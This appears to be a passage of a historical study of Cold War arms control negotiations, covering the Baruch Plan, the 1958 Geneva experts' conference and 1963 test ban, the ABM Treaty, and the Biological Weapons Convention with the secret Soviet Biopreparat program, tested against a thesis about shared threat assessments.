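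The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed. National power stations could use "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed would be very hard to turn into bombs. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, the Acheson-Lilienthal report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

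President Truman then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier who did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Baruch kept most of the plan but added penalties and a provision ending the veto in atomic matters. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival proposal five days after Baruch presented his.

| Issue | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Soviet proposal, 19 June 1946 |
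|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An international authority manages dangerous activities and inspects the rest | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
| Sanctions | Swift punishment that no great power can veto | Each state punishes violations under its own law, and the veto stays |
| Order of steps | A survey of Soviet resources comes first, and the United States gives up its bombs last | States destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |

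### What the scientists found in 1946

The two proposals were far apart, so the delegates asked a committee of scientists, one from each country, whether effective control was possible at all. The scientists met almost daily in August. Their answer, adopted unanimously on 26 September, appears in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946). They saw no scientific reason "for supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible", but expressly left open whether it was politically feasible. The Soviet member voted in favour but added that most of the conclusions were hypothetical because the committee's information was so limited.

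The commission then studied safeguards for each step from the uranium mine to the reactor. Guards, weighing and free access for inspectors could protect mines and refineries. But in the plants that separate the explosive form of uranium, nobody could measure the material going in and out reliably enough to be sure of noticing a theft, so the commission wanted an international agency to manage those plants. It also thought that inspectors would have almost no chance of catching the secret assembly of a bomb, so controls had to prevent anyone from accumulating the fuel.

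The governments still disagreed. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report based on Baruch's principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had no chance of being adopted because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council.

### Inspection, sanctions and the order of steps

The Soviet position on inspection shifted, at least on paper. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a Soviet physicist, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. By 9 November Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. But inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have shown the Americans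 which sites to attack, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The quarrel over sanctions took up much time but probably mattered least. Baruch made the veto his main issue. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, a veto in the UN Security Council could not stop the others from responding however they liked, including by going to war.

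The order of steps was a more serious obstacle. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and plants early, and the United States could then withdraw, keeping the information and its bombs. Wallace compared this to a card game in which Moscow had to show both its cards before Washington decided whether to go on playing. The Soviet proposal would instead have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone knew whether inspection worked. Guidance for American military representatives, published by the State Department, required satisfactory controls before any disclosure. Neither side trusted the other enough to accept being vulnerable during the transition.

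Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Many American officials saw the bomb as a source of diplomatic power and were not very worried about an arms race, because they expected to win it. Stalin does not seem to have feared an arms race either. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, although historians know much less about the Soviet side.

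The scientists had agreed that a remedy could work, but their governments never agreed on the threat, so the precondition thesis predicts the failure. The failure counts against the more hopeful idea that rival scientists who solve the technical problem together will persuade their governments to cooperate.

### The experts' conference of 1958

For the next decade Washington wanted controls before any ban on weapons, and Moscow wanted the ban first. In 1957 diplomats from both countries suggested starting with a smaller step, ending nuclear tests. According to the historian Kai-Henrik Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), President Eisenhower then refused to hold political talks until scientists from both sides had agreed on how to detect violations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected a delaying tactic and objected that technical experts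 could not solve political problems, but he agreed to the scientists' talks in May 1958.

Eisenhower had in effect required experts to agree on how to detect nuclear tests before he would negotiate, though not on how dangerous the tests were. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said the American scientists would need no political guidance.

Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Underground tests were the hardest problem, because a deeply buried bomb may release no radioactive cloud and shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. The experts had seismic data from only one underground explosion, the American Rainier test, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). They nevertheless agreed that a "workable and effective control system" was feasible. They recommended 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships, according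 to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*.

This agreement did start negotiations. Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of talks, and to renew the suspension annually if inspection was working (statement in the American Presidency Project). The Pentagon and the American Atomic Energy Commission had doubts, but *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, commented that the two leaders could hardly have done less given the scientists' conclusions.

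Washington took the conclusion as a reason to build the control system. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Moscow instead saw it as a reason to stop testing at once, since everyone now agreed that monitoring was possible and the two sides no longer had to agree on inspection first.

### How the consensus came apart

In October 1958, two months after the conference, the United States set off seven more underground explosions. Five produced useful seismic signals, and American seismologists concluded that small tests were considerably harder to detect than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When scientists from both sides met again in November 1959, they disagreed about almost everything.

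Barth gives the two formulas that they drew from the same explosions. *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

| Yield (kilotons) | Magnitude by the American formula | Magnitude by the Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 4.65 | 4.87 |
| 45 | 5.30 | 5.30 |

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge for smaller bombs, which a cheating state could hide more easily. A gap of half a magnitude matters because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now raised the figure to 25,000, and the Soviet scientists eventually lowered it to 3,000. Monitors would have to pick out a small test from about eight times as many earthquakes if the American figure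 was right than if the Soviet one was.

Part of the difference came from which measurements each side trusted. The Soviet scientists left out two Californian stations with unusually low readings and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the blast, where they considered the signals unreliable. The Americans kept all the readings, and their statistician, John Tukey, said that most of his profession would look at the Soviet procedure "in a very peculiar way". The Soviet scientists replied that the American seismographs did not match the specifications agreed in 1958.

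A new theory deepened the disagreement. At the suggestion of Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed the ban, researchers at the RAND Corporation had calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. If they were right, a country could hide a test 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet scientists answered that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. The theory was sound in principle, and in a 1966 American test, a salt cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70.

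In 1959 every scientist's position matched his nationality, but Barth found no instruction to the Americans to emphasise disagreement and no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The American Hans Bethe defended the cavity theory even though he wanted a test ban. The data were sparse enough to support several interpretations. The Americans distrusted Moscow and wanted a system that would catch small tests, while the Soviet delegation wanted to save the 1958 report because it supported an immediate ban.

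How much evidence the scientists demanded depended partly on how far their governments already trusted each other, which counts against the expectation that joint science creates trust between rivals. Eisenhower's rule had also encouraged them to reach a consensus based on evidence from one explosion. The head of the Soviet delegation, Yevgeny Fedorov, then treated the report almost as a legal text, which made it harder to correct.

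### The treaty of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Barth attributes this omission to the scientists' quarrel over underground tests.

Each government could check the other's compliance with most of the treaty using instruments outside the other's territory. Moscow had demonstrated this kind of monitoring in 1958, when it listed 32 American tests in the Pacific, more than Washington had announced.

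Underground tests were still hard to verify. In March 1962, American and British experts thought that Western instruments could detect events in the Soviet Union down to about magnitude 4.75, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962). Under the 1959 formulas, that magnitude corresponds to a bomb of about 13 kilotons by the American calculation, or 7 by the Soviet one. The Geneva network would detect much smaller events, but it would also pick up about 1,000 shallow ones a year, some of which would need closer examination. By early 1963, Khrushchev was offering two or three inspections a year, and President Kennedy's negotiators wanted seven.

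People usually give three reasons for the 1963 test ban treaty: fear of fallout, the Cuban missile crisis, and the leadership of Kennedy and Khrushchev. Fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after a test, explains why the treaty still allowed underground tests, which release little of it. It doesn't explain why the governments signed in 1963, because the public had been alarmed since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists disagreed in public about how many people fallout would kill, and the governments signed without settling the question.

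The idea of leaving out underground tests was not new either. Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, and the American and British governments offered a treaty much like the final one in August 1962. Khrushchev refused both times, so the main change between the summers of 1962 and 1963 was in the Soviet position.

The missile crisis of October 1962 fell between those summers, and Barth credits it with pushing both governments into a concentrated effort. Even so, talks on a complete ban dragged on for months afterwards and failed. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. In July, as his quarrel with China was breaking into the open, Khrushchev accepted the partial ban, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in under two weeks. The crisis probably made both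 men want an agreement, but Khrushchev's decision to stop insisting on a complete ban made one possible.

The crisis may have given both leaders the same fear of nuclear war without any help from scientists, which would support the precondition thesis. But the treaty did little to prevent a war, and it also served other interests. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, cites the scholar Hedley Bull's view that the superpowers' agreements of 1963 to 1972 protected a distribution of power that suited them both. A ban on atmospheric tests made it harder for newcomers to develop bombs, and France and China refused to sign.

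The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race. Both superpowers exploded more bombs after 1963 than before, but did so underground. The dispute also led to better science, because the American defence department increased government funding for seismology research more than 30-fold in the early 1960s. Even so, governments did not open a comprehensive ban for signature until 1996, although Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical issues had all become apparent by 1963.

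### Why anyone would limit a defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. In the 1950s and 1960s, American strategists such as Thomas Schelling developed a theory of deterrence and concluded from it that such weapons are dangerous, although most people at first think they are harmless.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each (the numbers are invented), and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. A defence that can stop 100 missiles does little for a country that is attacked first, because 900 will get through. But if that country attacks first, its defence can stop all 100 missiles its rival has left. Each side would then have a reason to strike early in a crisis. A country facing such a defence would also build more missiles to be sure it could retaliate, which would speed up the arms race.

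Nobody could test this reasoning, but Adler argues that it became influential. He says the American government took the theory from its own experts and made it the basis for negotiations, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. Adler's experts were a national community, unlike Haas's ozone scientists, who worked across borders from early on.

One route was the Pugwash conferences, international meetings of scientists that began in 1957 in Pugwash, Canada. Soviet scientists attended with their government's approval and could report to it afterwards. At the 1964 meeting in India, two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented the case against missile defence, and many of their Soviet colleagues were sceptical. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who angrily defended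 the right to protect his people. But in 1970 Moscow accepted low limits on missile defence in principle.

This sequence fits Adler's argument that Soviet leaders had learned the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation. By 1970 the United States had begun building its own missile defences and was ahead in the electronics and computing they required. A Soviet leader who strongly favoured missile defence could still have wanted to stop the Americans from building a better system.

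### What Moscow and Washington wanted in 1972

Soviet military writers in the 1960s generally held that their country should prepare to fight and survive a nuclear war, and the Soviet Union built a missile defence around Moscow. Trachtenberg (2021), a critic of arms control, argues in *Overselling and Underperforming* that the Soviet Union went on to deploy ever more capable forces and to circumvent or violate its agreements. If Soviet leaders had fully accepted the American theory, they would have had less reason to build large, accurate missiles that could threaten American missiles in their silos. But the United States was improving its own missiles too, so the build-up is weak evidence of a distinct Soviet doctrine.

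There is also evidence on the other side. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, reported that Soviet negotiators opened the talks in 1969 by saying that whoever started a nuclear war would be committing suicide. They could have accepted this as a fact without agreeing that governments should use a treaty to keep it true. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, calls the evidence on Soviet motives "limited and mixed", but sees reason to believe that Moscow still wanted some margin of superiority.

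The American records are much fuller, and they show that American officials also disagreed about missile defence. Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, and Secretary of State William Rogers accepted the theory that defences were dangerous and wanted to ban them. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American technology would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted to deploy the 12-site Safeguard system.

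Congress brought the two camps together. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on the two-site first phase of Safeguard, and the vice-president had to break the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get 12 sites soon and began to support a strict treaty, because it would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress was willing to fund. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed very low limits, and the Soviet side accepted the principle immediately.

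Maurer's best evidence is that Laird and Packard at the Pentagon tried to change the offer when Congress seemed likely to pay for more sites after all. In 1971 they pressed for four American sites and one Soviet site. Later they wanted thousands of interceptors around American missile silos while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow system. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal terms, and the treaty of May 1972 allowed two sites each, later reduced to one.

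Laird and Packard still got much of what they wanted. The treaty allowed some testing and did not ban research on new kinds of defence, and either side could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Smith could see the treaty as a permanent limit on a dangerous technology, and Laird as a pause in which the United States would improve its own technology. The Reagan administration tested the treaty's limits in the 1980s, and the United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was withdrawing.

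The treaty was thus an incompletely theorised agreement within the American government, whose officials supported it for different reasons. This is compatible with Adler's account of where the proposal came from. Without the American theory, it is hard to see why anyone would have thought of limiting defences, and the theory did persuade Smith, Rogers and McNamara. But Adler also describes a shared understanding between the superpowers, and Maurer's account shows that the treaty did not depend on one. If the danger was that missile defence could destabilise deterrence, Laird and Packard did not share that assessment, yet they supported the treaty for as long as it suited their plans. Of the three negotiations, this is the clearest counterexample to the precondition thesis.

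### Leaving the dispute out

In 1963, and again in 1972, the negotiators made progress by dropping the subject on which they could not agree. In 1972 the two governments signed an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles alongside the ABM Treaty. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009), Washington aimed to slow the Soviet build-up, and nobody seriously considered reductions. The agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, partly because the two sides could not agree on how to inspect or test for such a limit.

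This method works only if the disputed part can be separated from the rest. Underground tests could be separated because a government could stop testing in the air and continue below ground. In 1946, negotiators could not separate weapons from civilian nuclear power in this way. The UN commission found that the production of reactor fuel and bomb fuel was identical until a very late stage, so a treaty that controlled weapons but ignored civilian plants would still have left states a way to make a bomb.

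The failure also differed from the two successes in how compliance was to be verified. The American plan of 1946 would have required foreign inspectors and managers inside Soviet plants. Governments could check compliance with the 1963 treaty using their own instruments, and with the 1972 agreements largely by satellite, so neither side had to open its territory to the other.

By then the balance of power had changed as well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other. The same may be true of the ABM Treaty, since equal limits are easier to accept when neither side is far ahead. Three negotiations between the same two countries cannot show whether this equality or easier verification mattered more, because both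 developed during the 1960s.

Leaving a dispute out of an agreement also allows rivals to compete in that area. Both superpowers put several warheads on each missile, and their combined number of strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

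## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet program

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention six weeks before they signed the ABM Treaty. The convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germ weapons. It provides for no inspections, and the satellites that can count missile launchers cannot see what a laboratory is growing. The Soviet government had already decided to build a larger and more modern germ weapons program when its diplomats signed the convention.

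| Date | The treaty | The weapons |
|---|---|---|
| August 1968 | Britain proposes a separate treaty on biological weapons | |
| July 1969 | UN experts report on the weapons' effects; Britain submits a draft treaty | |
| 25 November 1969 | | Nixon renounces biological weapons |
| 30 March 1971 | Moscow drops its demand for a joint ban on gas and germs | |
| 5 August 1971 | The two blocs submit identical drafts | |
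| End of 1971 | | The Soviet Central Committee approves a huge expansion |
| 10 April 1972 | Governments sign the convention | |
| 1973 | | Moscow sets up Biopreparat as a civilian cover |
| 26 March 1975 | The convention enters into force | |
| April 1979 | | Anthrax kills at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk |
| October 1989 | | Vladimir Pasechnik defects to Britain |
| 1992 | | Yeltsin admits the program |

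### From the British proposal to the signing

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germs in war but let states keep both. Diplomats kept treating the two kinds of weapon together until August 1968, when Britain proposed a separate treaty against biological warfare in a paper. Armies held large stocks of gas and had used it, so a ban on gas looked years away, whereas hardly any army had used germs. Britain conceded in the paper that nobody could verify a ban on germ weapons in the usual sense, but recommended one anyway. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) traces the convention's promise of help for victims of an attack to the same paper.

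In July 1969 the UN published a unanimous report on chemical and biological weapons by 14 experts from 14 countries. They included the Soviet chemist Oleg Reutov and the American physician Ivan Bennett. The experts estimated that one bomber carrying ten tonnes of a biological agent might affect up to 100,000 square kilometres, compared with up to 300 for a one-megaton nuclear bomb. They also warned that the effects would be hard to predict or contain, and that even a developing country could acquire a limited capability.

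That November, President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and confine itself to defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. At the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body negotiating the treaty, the American delegate expressed disappointment that other key countries had not yet done the same.

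The Soviet Union and its allies still wanted a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, as did many non-aligned countries. In February 1971 a newspaper headline reported that the Soviets were about to press for a joint ban, according to *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of documents by CBW Events. But on 30 March they submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. In *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, written the same day, Guhin told Henry Kissinger that it looked very similar to the British draft. He thought Moscow was apparently counting on the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol before long. If Moscow had accepted a separate treaty in exchange for ratification, it had to wait until 1975 for the United States to ratify.

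In the spring of 1971, Kissinger approved negotiations in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. On 5 August, the United States and seven members of the Soviet bloc submitted drafts that differed only in their titles (Office of the Historian, *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling*, 1971).

Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the superpowers removed the ban on research and the provision for on-site verification from the British text. This somewhat overstates the verification in the British draft, which would have let the UN investigate complaints, including complaints that a state had used germ weapons, but did not provide for routine inspections. Under the final treaty, a member that suspects cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security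 Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### What each government thought the weapons were worth

Nixon's advisers doubted that germ weapons would be much use to the United States. The wind could carry a cloud of bacteria off target, and victims take days to fall ill, so the weapons would not stop an advancing army. They also added little to nuclear missiles as a threat against enemy cities. Nixon himself spoke of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" (Suresh 2025, *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention*). The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed and wanted to keep some offensive capability.

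The advisers considered the weapons dangerous. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, argued that germ weapons could give poorer states a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale. A country that already had nuclear weapons would lose by showing others how to make germ weapons. On this reasoning, the United States should give up its own program and discourage other countries from starting one.

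Historians know much less about Soviet thinking. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the Soviet documents from the time are still secret. He draws mainly on *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the 2012 history he wrote with Milton Leitenberg, for which they interviewed scientists from the program's civilian side. None of those scientists was cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions, so their accounts of motives are partly second-hand.

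Zilinskas credits two men with winning approval for the expansion, which he dates to between 1969 and 1971. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and had suppressed his opponents. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up in the new field of genetic engineering. Colleagues remembered him saying that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no interest in weapons for their own sake.

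The other was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military's biological program since 1954 and did believe in the weapons. He had to overcome officials in his own ministry who thought the program had achieved little and that the growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. They lost the argument, although their view was roughly the one that had prevailed in Washington.

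The Soviet military's plans for using the weapons are uncertain. Scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they might be used against survivors of a nuclear war with the United States, or against China, which the Soviet Union had fought on the border in 1969. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes waves of plague following the nuclear destruction of American cities. But Leitenberg found no evidence of a long-range missile warhead for germs, and the bomber systems the military produced could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. He concludes that the targets must have been NATO forces and installations in and around Europe. The scientists' stories of attacks on American cities may describe an ambition the military never had the means to carry out.

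### What Moscow believed about the American program

Soviet officials had reasons to doubt Nixon's announcement. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were about to become a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. All the weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings where they heard that the American program continued and that the Soviet Union had to match it. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism.

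American publications seemed to confirm the warnings. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article on "ethnic weapons", which would attack people whose genes made them vulnerable. A Soviet military journal would not have published such a piece without official approval, so Soviet readers could easily take the American article for policy. Advocates such as Smirnov could explain away the closed laboratories by claiming the Pentagon had moved the work to universities and private firms.

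Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the Soviet intelligence services must have had reports showing that the American program had ended. Officers and scientists further down were told something different. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to the General Staff, which used the figures to get money from the Politburo. Many people who worked on Soviet weapons therefore probably sincerely believed that the American program continued, while those with the best information were less likely to believe it.

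American intelligence also told Moscow that the program was continuing. Leitenberg dates the operation to 1965, when the FBI and the Army began sending false information about chemical and biological research through double agents. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) gives an example. Soviet observers had seen an American germ test near Johnston Island in the Pacific, and a double agent was to persuade them that the test had used a different germ and that the United States still had a vigorous program. After November 1969, the claim of a vigorous program contradicted the president. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of it only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by midyear.

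Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had inadvertently encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its biological weapons program by sending it false messages. The timing makes the suspicion reasonable, since the messages arrived while Soviet leaders were deciding on the expansion, and Leitenberg places the final approval a few months after the messages stopped.

The deception caused the expansion, though, only if Soviet leaders believed it and would otherwise have decided differently, and there is little evidence of either. The Soviet program began in 1928, when no other country had one, so it did not need an American rival to justify it. Ovchinnikov's fear of falling behind in genetics and Smirnov's faith in the weapons would have existed without any double agent. Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work, and Zilinskas does not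 include the deception among the six factors that he thinks explain the decision.

Leitenberg adds that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those papers date from 1986 to 1992, and officials who were discussing how to hide a program had little reason to record why their predecessors had expanded it. Even if the false reports did not persuade the top leaders, they could have given Smirnov something to show the sceptics in his ministry. The deception may have helped an existing campaign, but nobody has shown that it changed the outcome, and the files that could settle the question are closed.

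Whatever its effect in Moscow, the operation undermined an attempt to give both governments the same view of the danger. Nixon was publicly telling the Soviet Union the truth about American weapons while another part of his government paid agents to deny it. That truth mattered if Moscow was to feel safe without its own weapons.

### Biopreparat and its exposure

The first decree, which was secret, ordered work on modern biotechnology for the military and the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but answered to the Defence Ministry. A published decree of 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the new institutes a plausible reason to exist. The Defence, Health and Agriculture ministries ran other parts of the program. Leitenberg writes that together they had 40 to 50 research and production sites and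 a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea.

Much of the production capacity was reserved for emergencies. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of germs within a year if the leadership expected a major war. One of them, in Kazakhstan, had 20,000-litre fermenters. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems. Biologists had tried to make bacteria and viruses that were deadlier or could resist antibiotics, but the weapons in storage still used strains that had not been genetically engineered.

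In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The dispute became public in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva. Western scientists disagreed about the cause for more than a decade, and Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. He later led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Their 1994 paper in *Science* showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

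Proof of a wider program came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 (in late October according to Leitenberg, in March according to Zilinskas). In spring 1990 the American and British governments privately asked Moscow to shut the program down, and they raised it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the program existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. According to the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), the Soviet leadership debated how to maintain the cover-up even after Pasechnik had begun to talk.

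In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and he banned further work. That April an *Izvestiya* headline read, "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived". In September Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled, and the talks had lapsed by 1996. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russian officials went back to claiming that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

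### Why neither side insisted on inspection

The convention required the United States to give up weapons it had already renounced, and it was destroying its stocks on Nixon's orders by the time of the signing. In terms of the two games described at the start, the American government preferred to hold back whatever Moscow did, since it would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Soviet cheating would not have made it want to build biological weapons again, so it had less need to verify this treaty than one that limited missiles.

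Washington also did not sign out of trust in Moscow. On 31 March 1972, ten days before the signing, newspapers reported that Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, was urging the Soviet Union to destroy its germ weapons. Even if Moscow cheated, the United States could gain a rule that would discourage other countries from starting programs.

Soviet leaders seem to have preferred to build biological weapons regardless of what Washington did, and the absence of inspection was an advantage to them. Suppose a secret program is worth 10 to a government, and exposure would do 50 in damage through lost trade and goodwill. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below one in five. Soviet leaders had good reason to think it was lower. A vaccine plant and a germ weapons plant look much alike, and even within the General Staff few officers knew of the program. The program stayed largely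 hidden for 17 years after the convention was signed.

Refusing to sign would also have hurt Moscow, which was seeking better relations with the West, and would have drawn attention to its laboratories. Zilinskas quotes a remark attributed to Leonid Brezhnev at a Politburo meeting in 1971, that communists must "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credits and technology. But signing had one military drawback. A government cannot deter anyone with a weapon it denies having, so the program could be useful only as a surprise.

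Inspections would have been difficult even between governments that meant to comply. Suresh writes that the Soviet side feared spies posing as inspectors and that the United States resisted limits on its defensive research. Both governments would have faced the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. They avoided it by leaving inspections out of the convention, but they also gave up the only likely means of deterring the Soviet violation.

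### Cooperation, fraud or a norm that took time

A critic of the precondition thesis can cite the convention as cooperation without a shared threat assessment. The American government thought germ weapons were of little use to it and dangerous in other hands, while the Soviet leadership thought them worth a large secret investment. Their diplomats still agreed on the same text, so the signing itself is a clear counterexample to the thesis.

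The convention is a poor example beyond that level. It did not make either superpower give up a weapon that it wanted to keep, at least in its first 15 years. The Americans had disarmed before the treaty, and the Soviet program grew after it. Because the convention left both rivals free to do what they already intended, it is weak evidence on whether rivals can make sacrifices without agreeing on the danger. The ABM Treaty is better evidence, because it restricted defences that Laird and Packard had wanted.

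The convention may not have been a case of cooperation at all, since the dates suggest that Moscow was cheating from the start. The Central Committee approved the program's expansion after the joint draft was submitted but before the convention was signed, and the Soviet Union never interrupted the program to comply. Strictly, the violation began only in March 1975, when the convention took effect, but no Soviet plan to stop by then has come to light.

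The whole Soviet government did not necessarily conspire to trick the Americans. The program was so secret that the diplomats in Geneva may have known nothing about its expansion. The reversal of March 1971 could have served détente while a separate group of officials pursued the weapons, with only a few people at the top aware of both. The effect on compliance was the same either way, but if the diplomats were sincere, the United States would have learned nothing by questioning them.

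The charge of fraud also applies to only some members. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, ran a program in the 1980s, and so did South Africa, a full member. Most of the others never built biological weapons. Many would not have built them even without the treaty, so their record is only weak evidence that it restrained them.

A third view is that the convention created a norm and a legal basis that became useful later. When Pasechnik defected, the United States and Britain could accuse Moscow of breaking the treaty. Without it, they could only have complained about weapons the Soviet Union was legally entitled to own. The treaty also meant that Yeltsin was admitting a violation, and Russia's promise of access in September 1992 rested on the same obligation. American and European money then helped convert the Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites, and Leitenberg writes that visitors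 could confirm the sites were doing legitimate civilian work.

The treaty alone did not produce these results. It had been in force for 14 years before Pasechnik defected, and Gorbachev went on denying the program afterward. The admission came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia needed Western help. Even then, the legal basis was not enough to open the three main military laboratories, which were still closed when Leitenberg wrote. Soviet secrecy is better evidence that the norm had some force. Leaders who thought the promise meaningless would not have worked so hard to hide the breach, though they also wanted to keep the military advantage of surprise.

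CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in keeping germ weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. The convention had 189 members by May 2025, according to Lele's *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison. States banned the use of both kinds of weapon in 1925, but did not open a full ban on possessing chemical weapons for signature until 1993. In the meantime, both superpowers kept large stocks of chemical weapons, and Iraq used gas extensively against Iran. But armies also found gas more useful on the battlefield than germs, which could explain the difference even if the treaty had no effect.

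Each view fits a different level of cooperation. The governments cooperated in signing the treaty, but the Soviet Union did not comply with it. The treaty probably had some effect on the danger in later years, though nobody can measure how much.

### Which agreement was missing

Reutov and Bennett had signed the same account of what the weapons could do, and no evidence suggests that Soviet biologists privately thought it wrong, so the scientists were not the main obstacle. If anything, the leaders who approved the expansion were convinced that germs could kill on an enormous scale. A government that wants to threaten or defeat an enemy may treat a report that ten tonnes of bacteria could affect 100,000 square kilometres as a reason to build such weapons.

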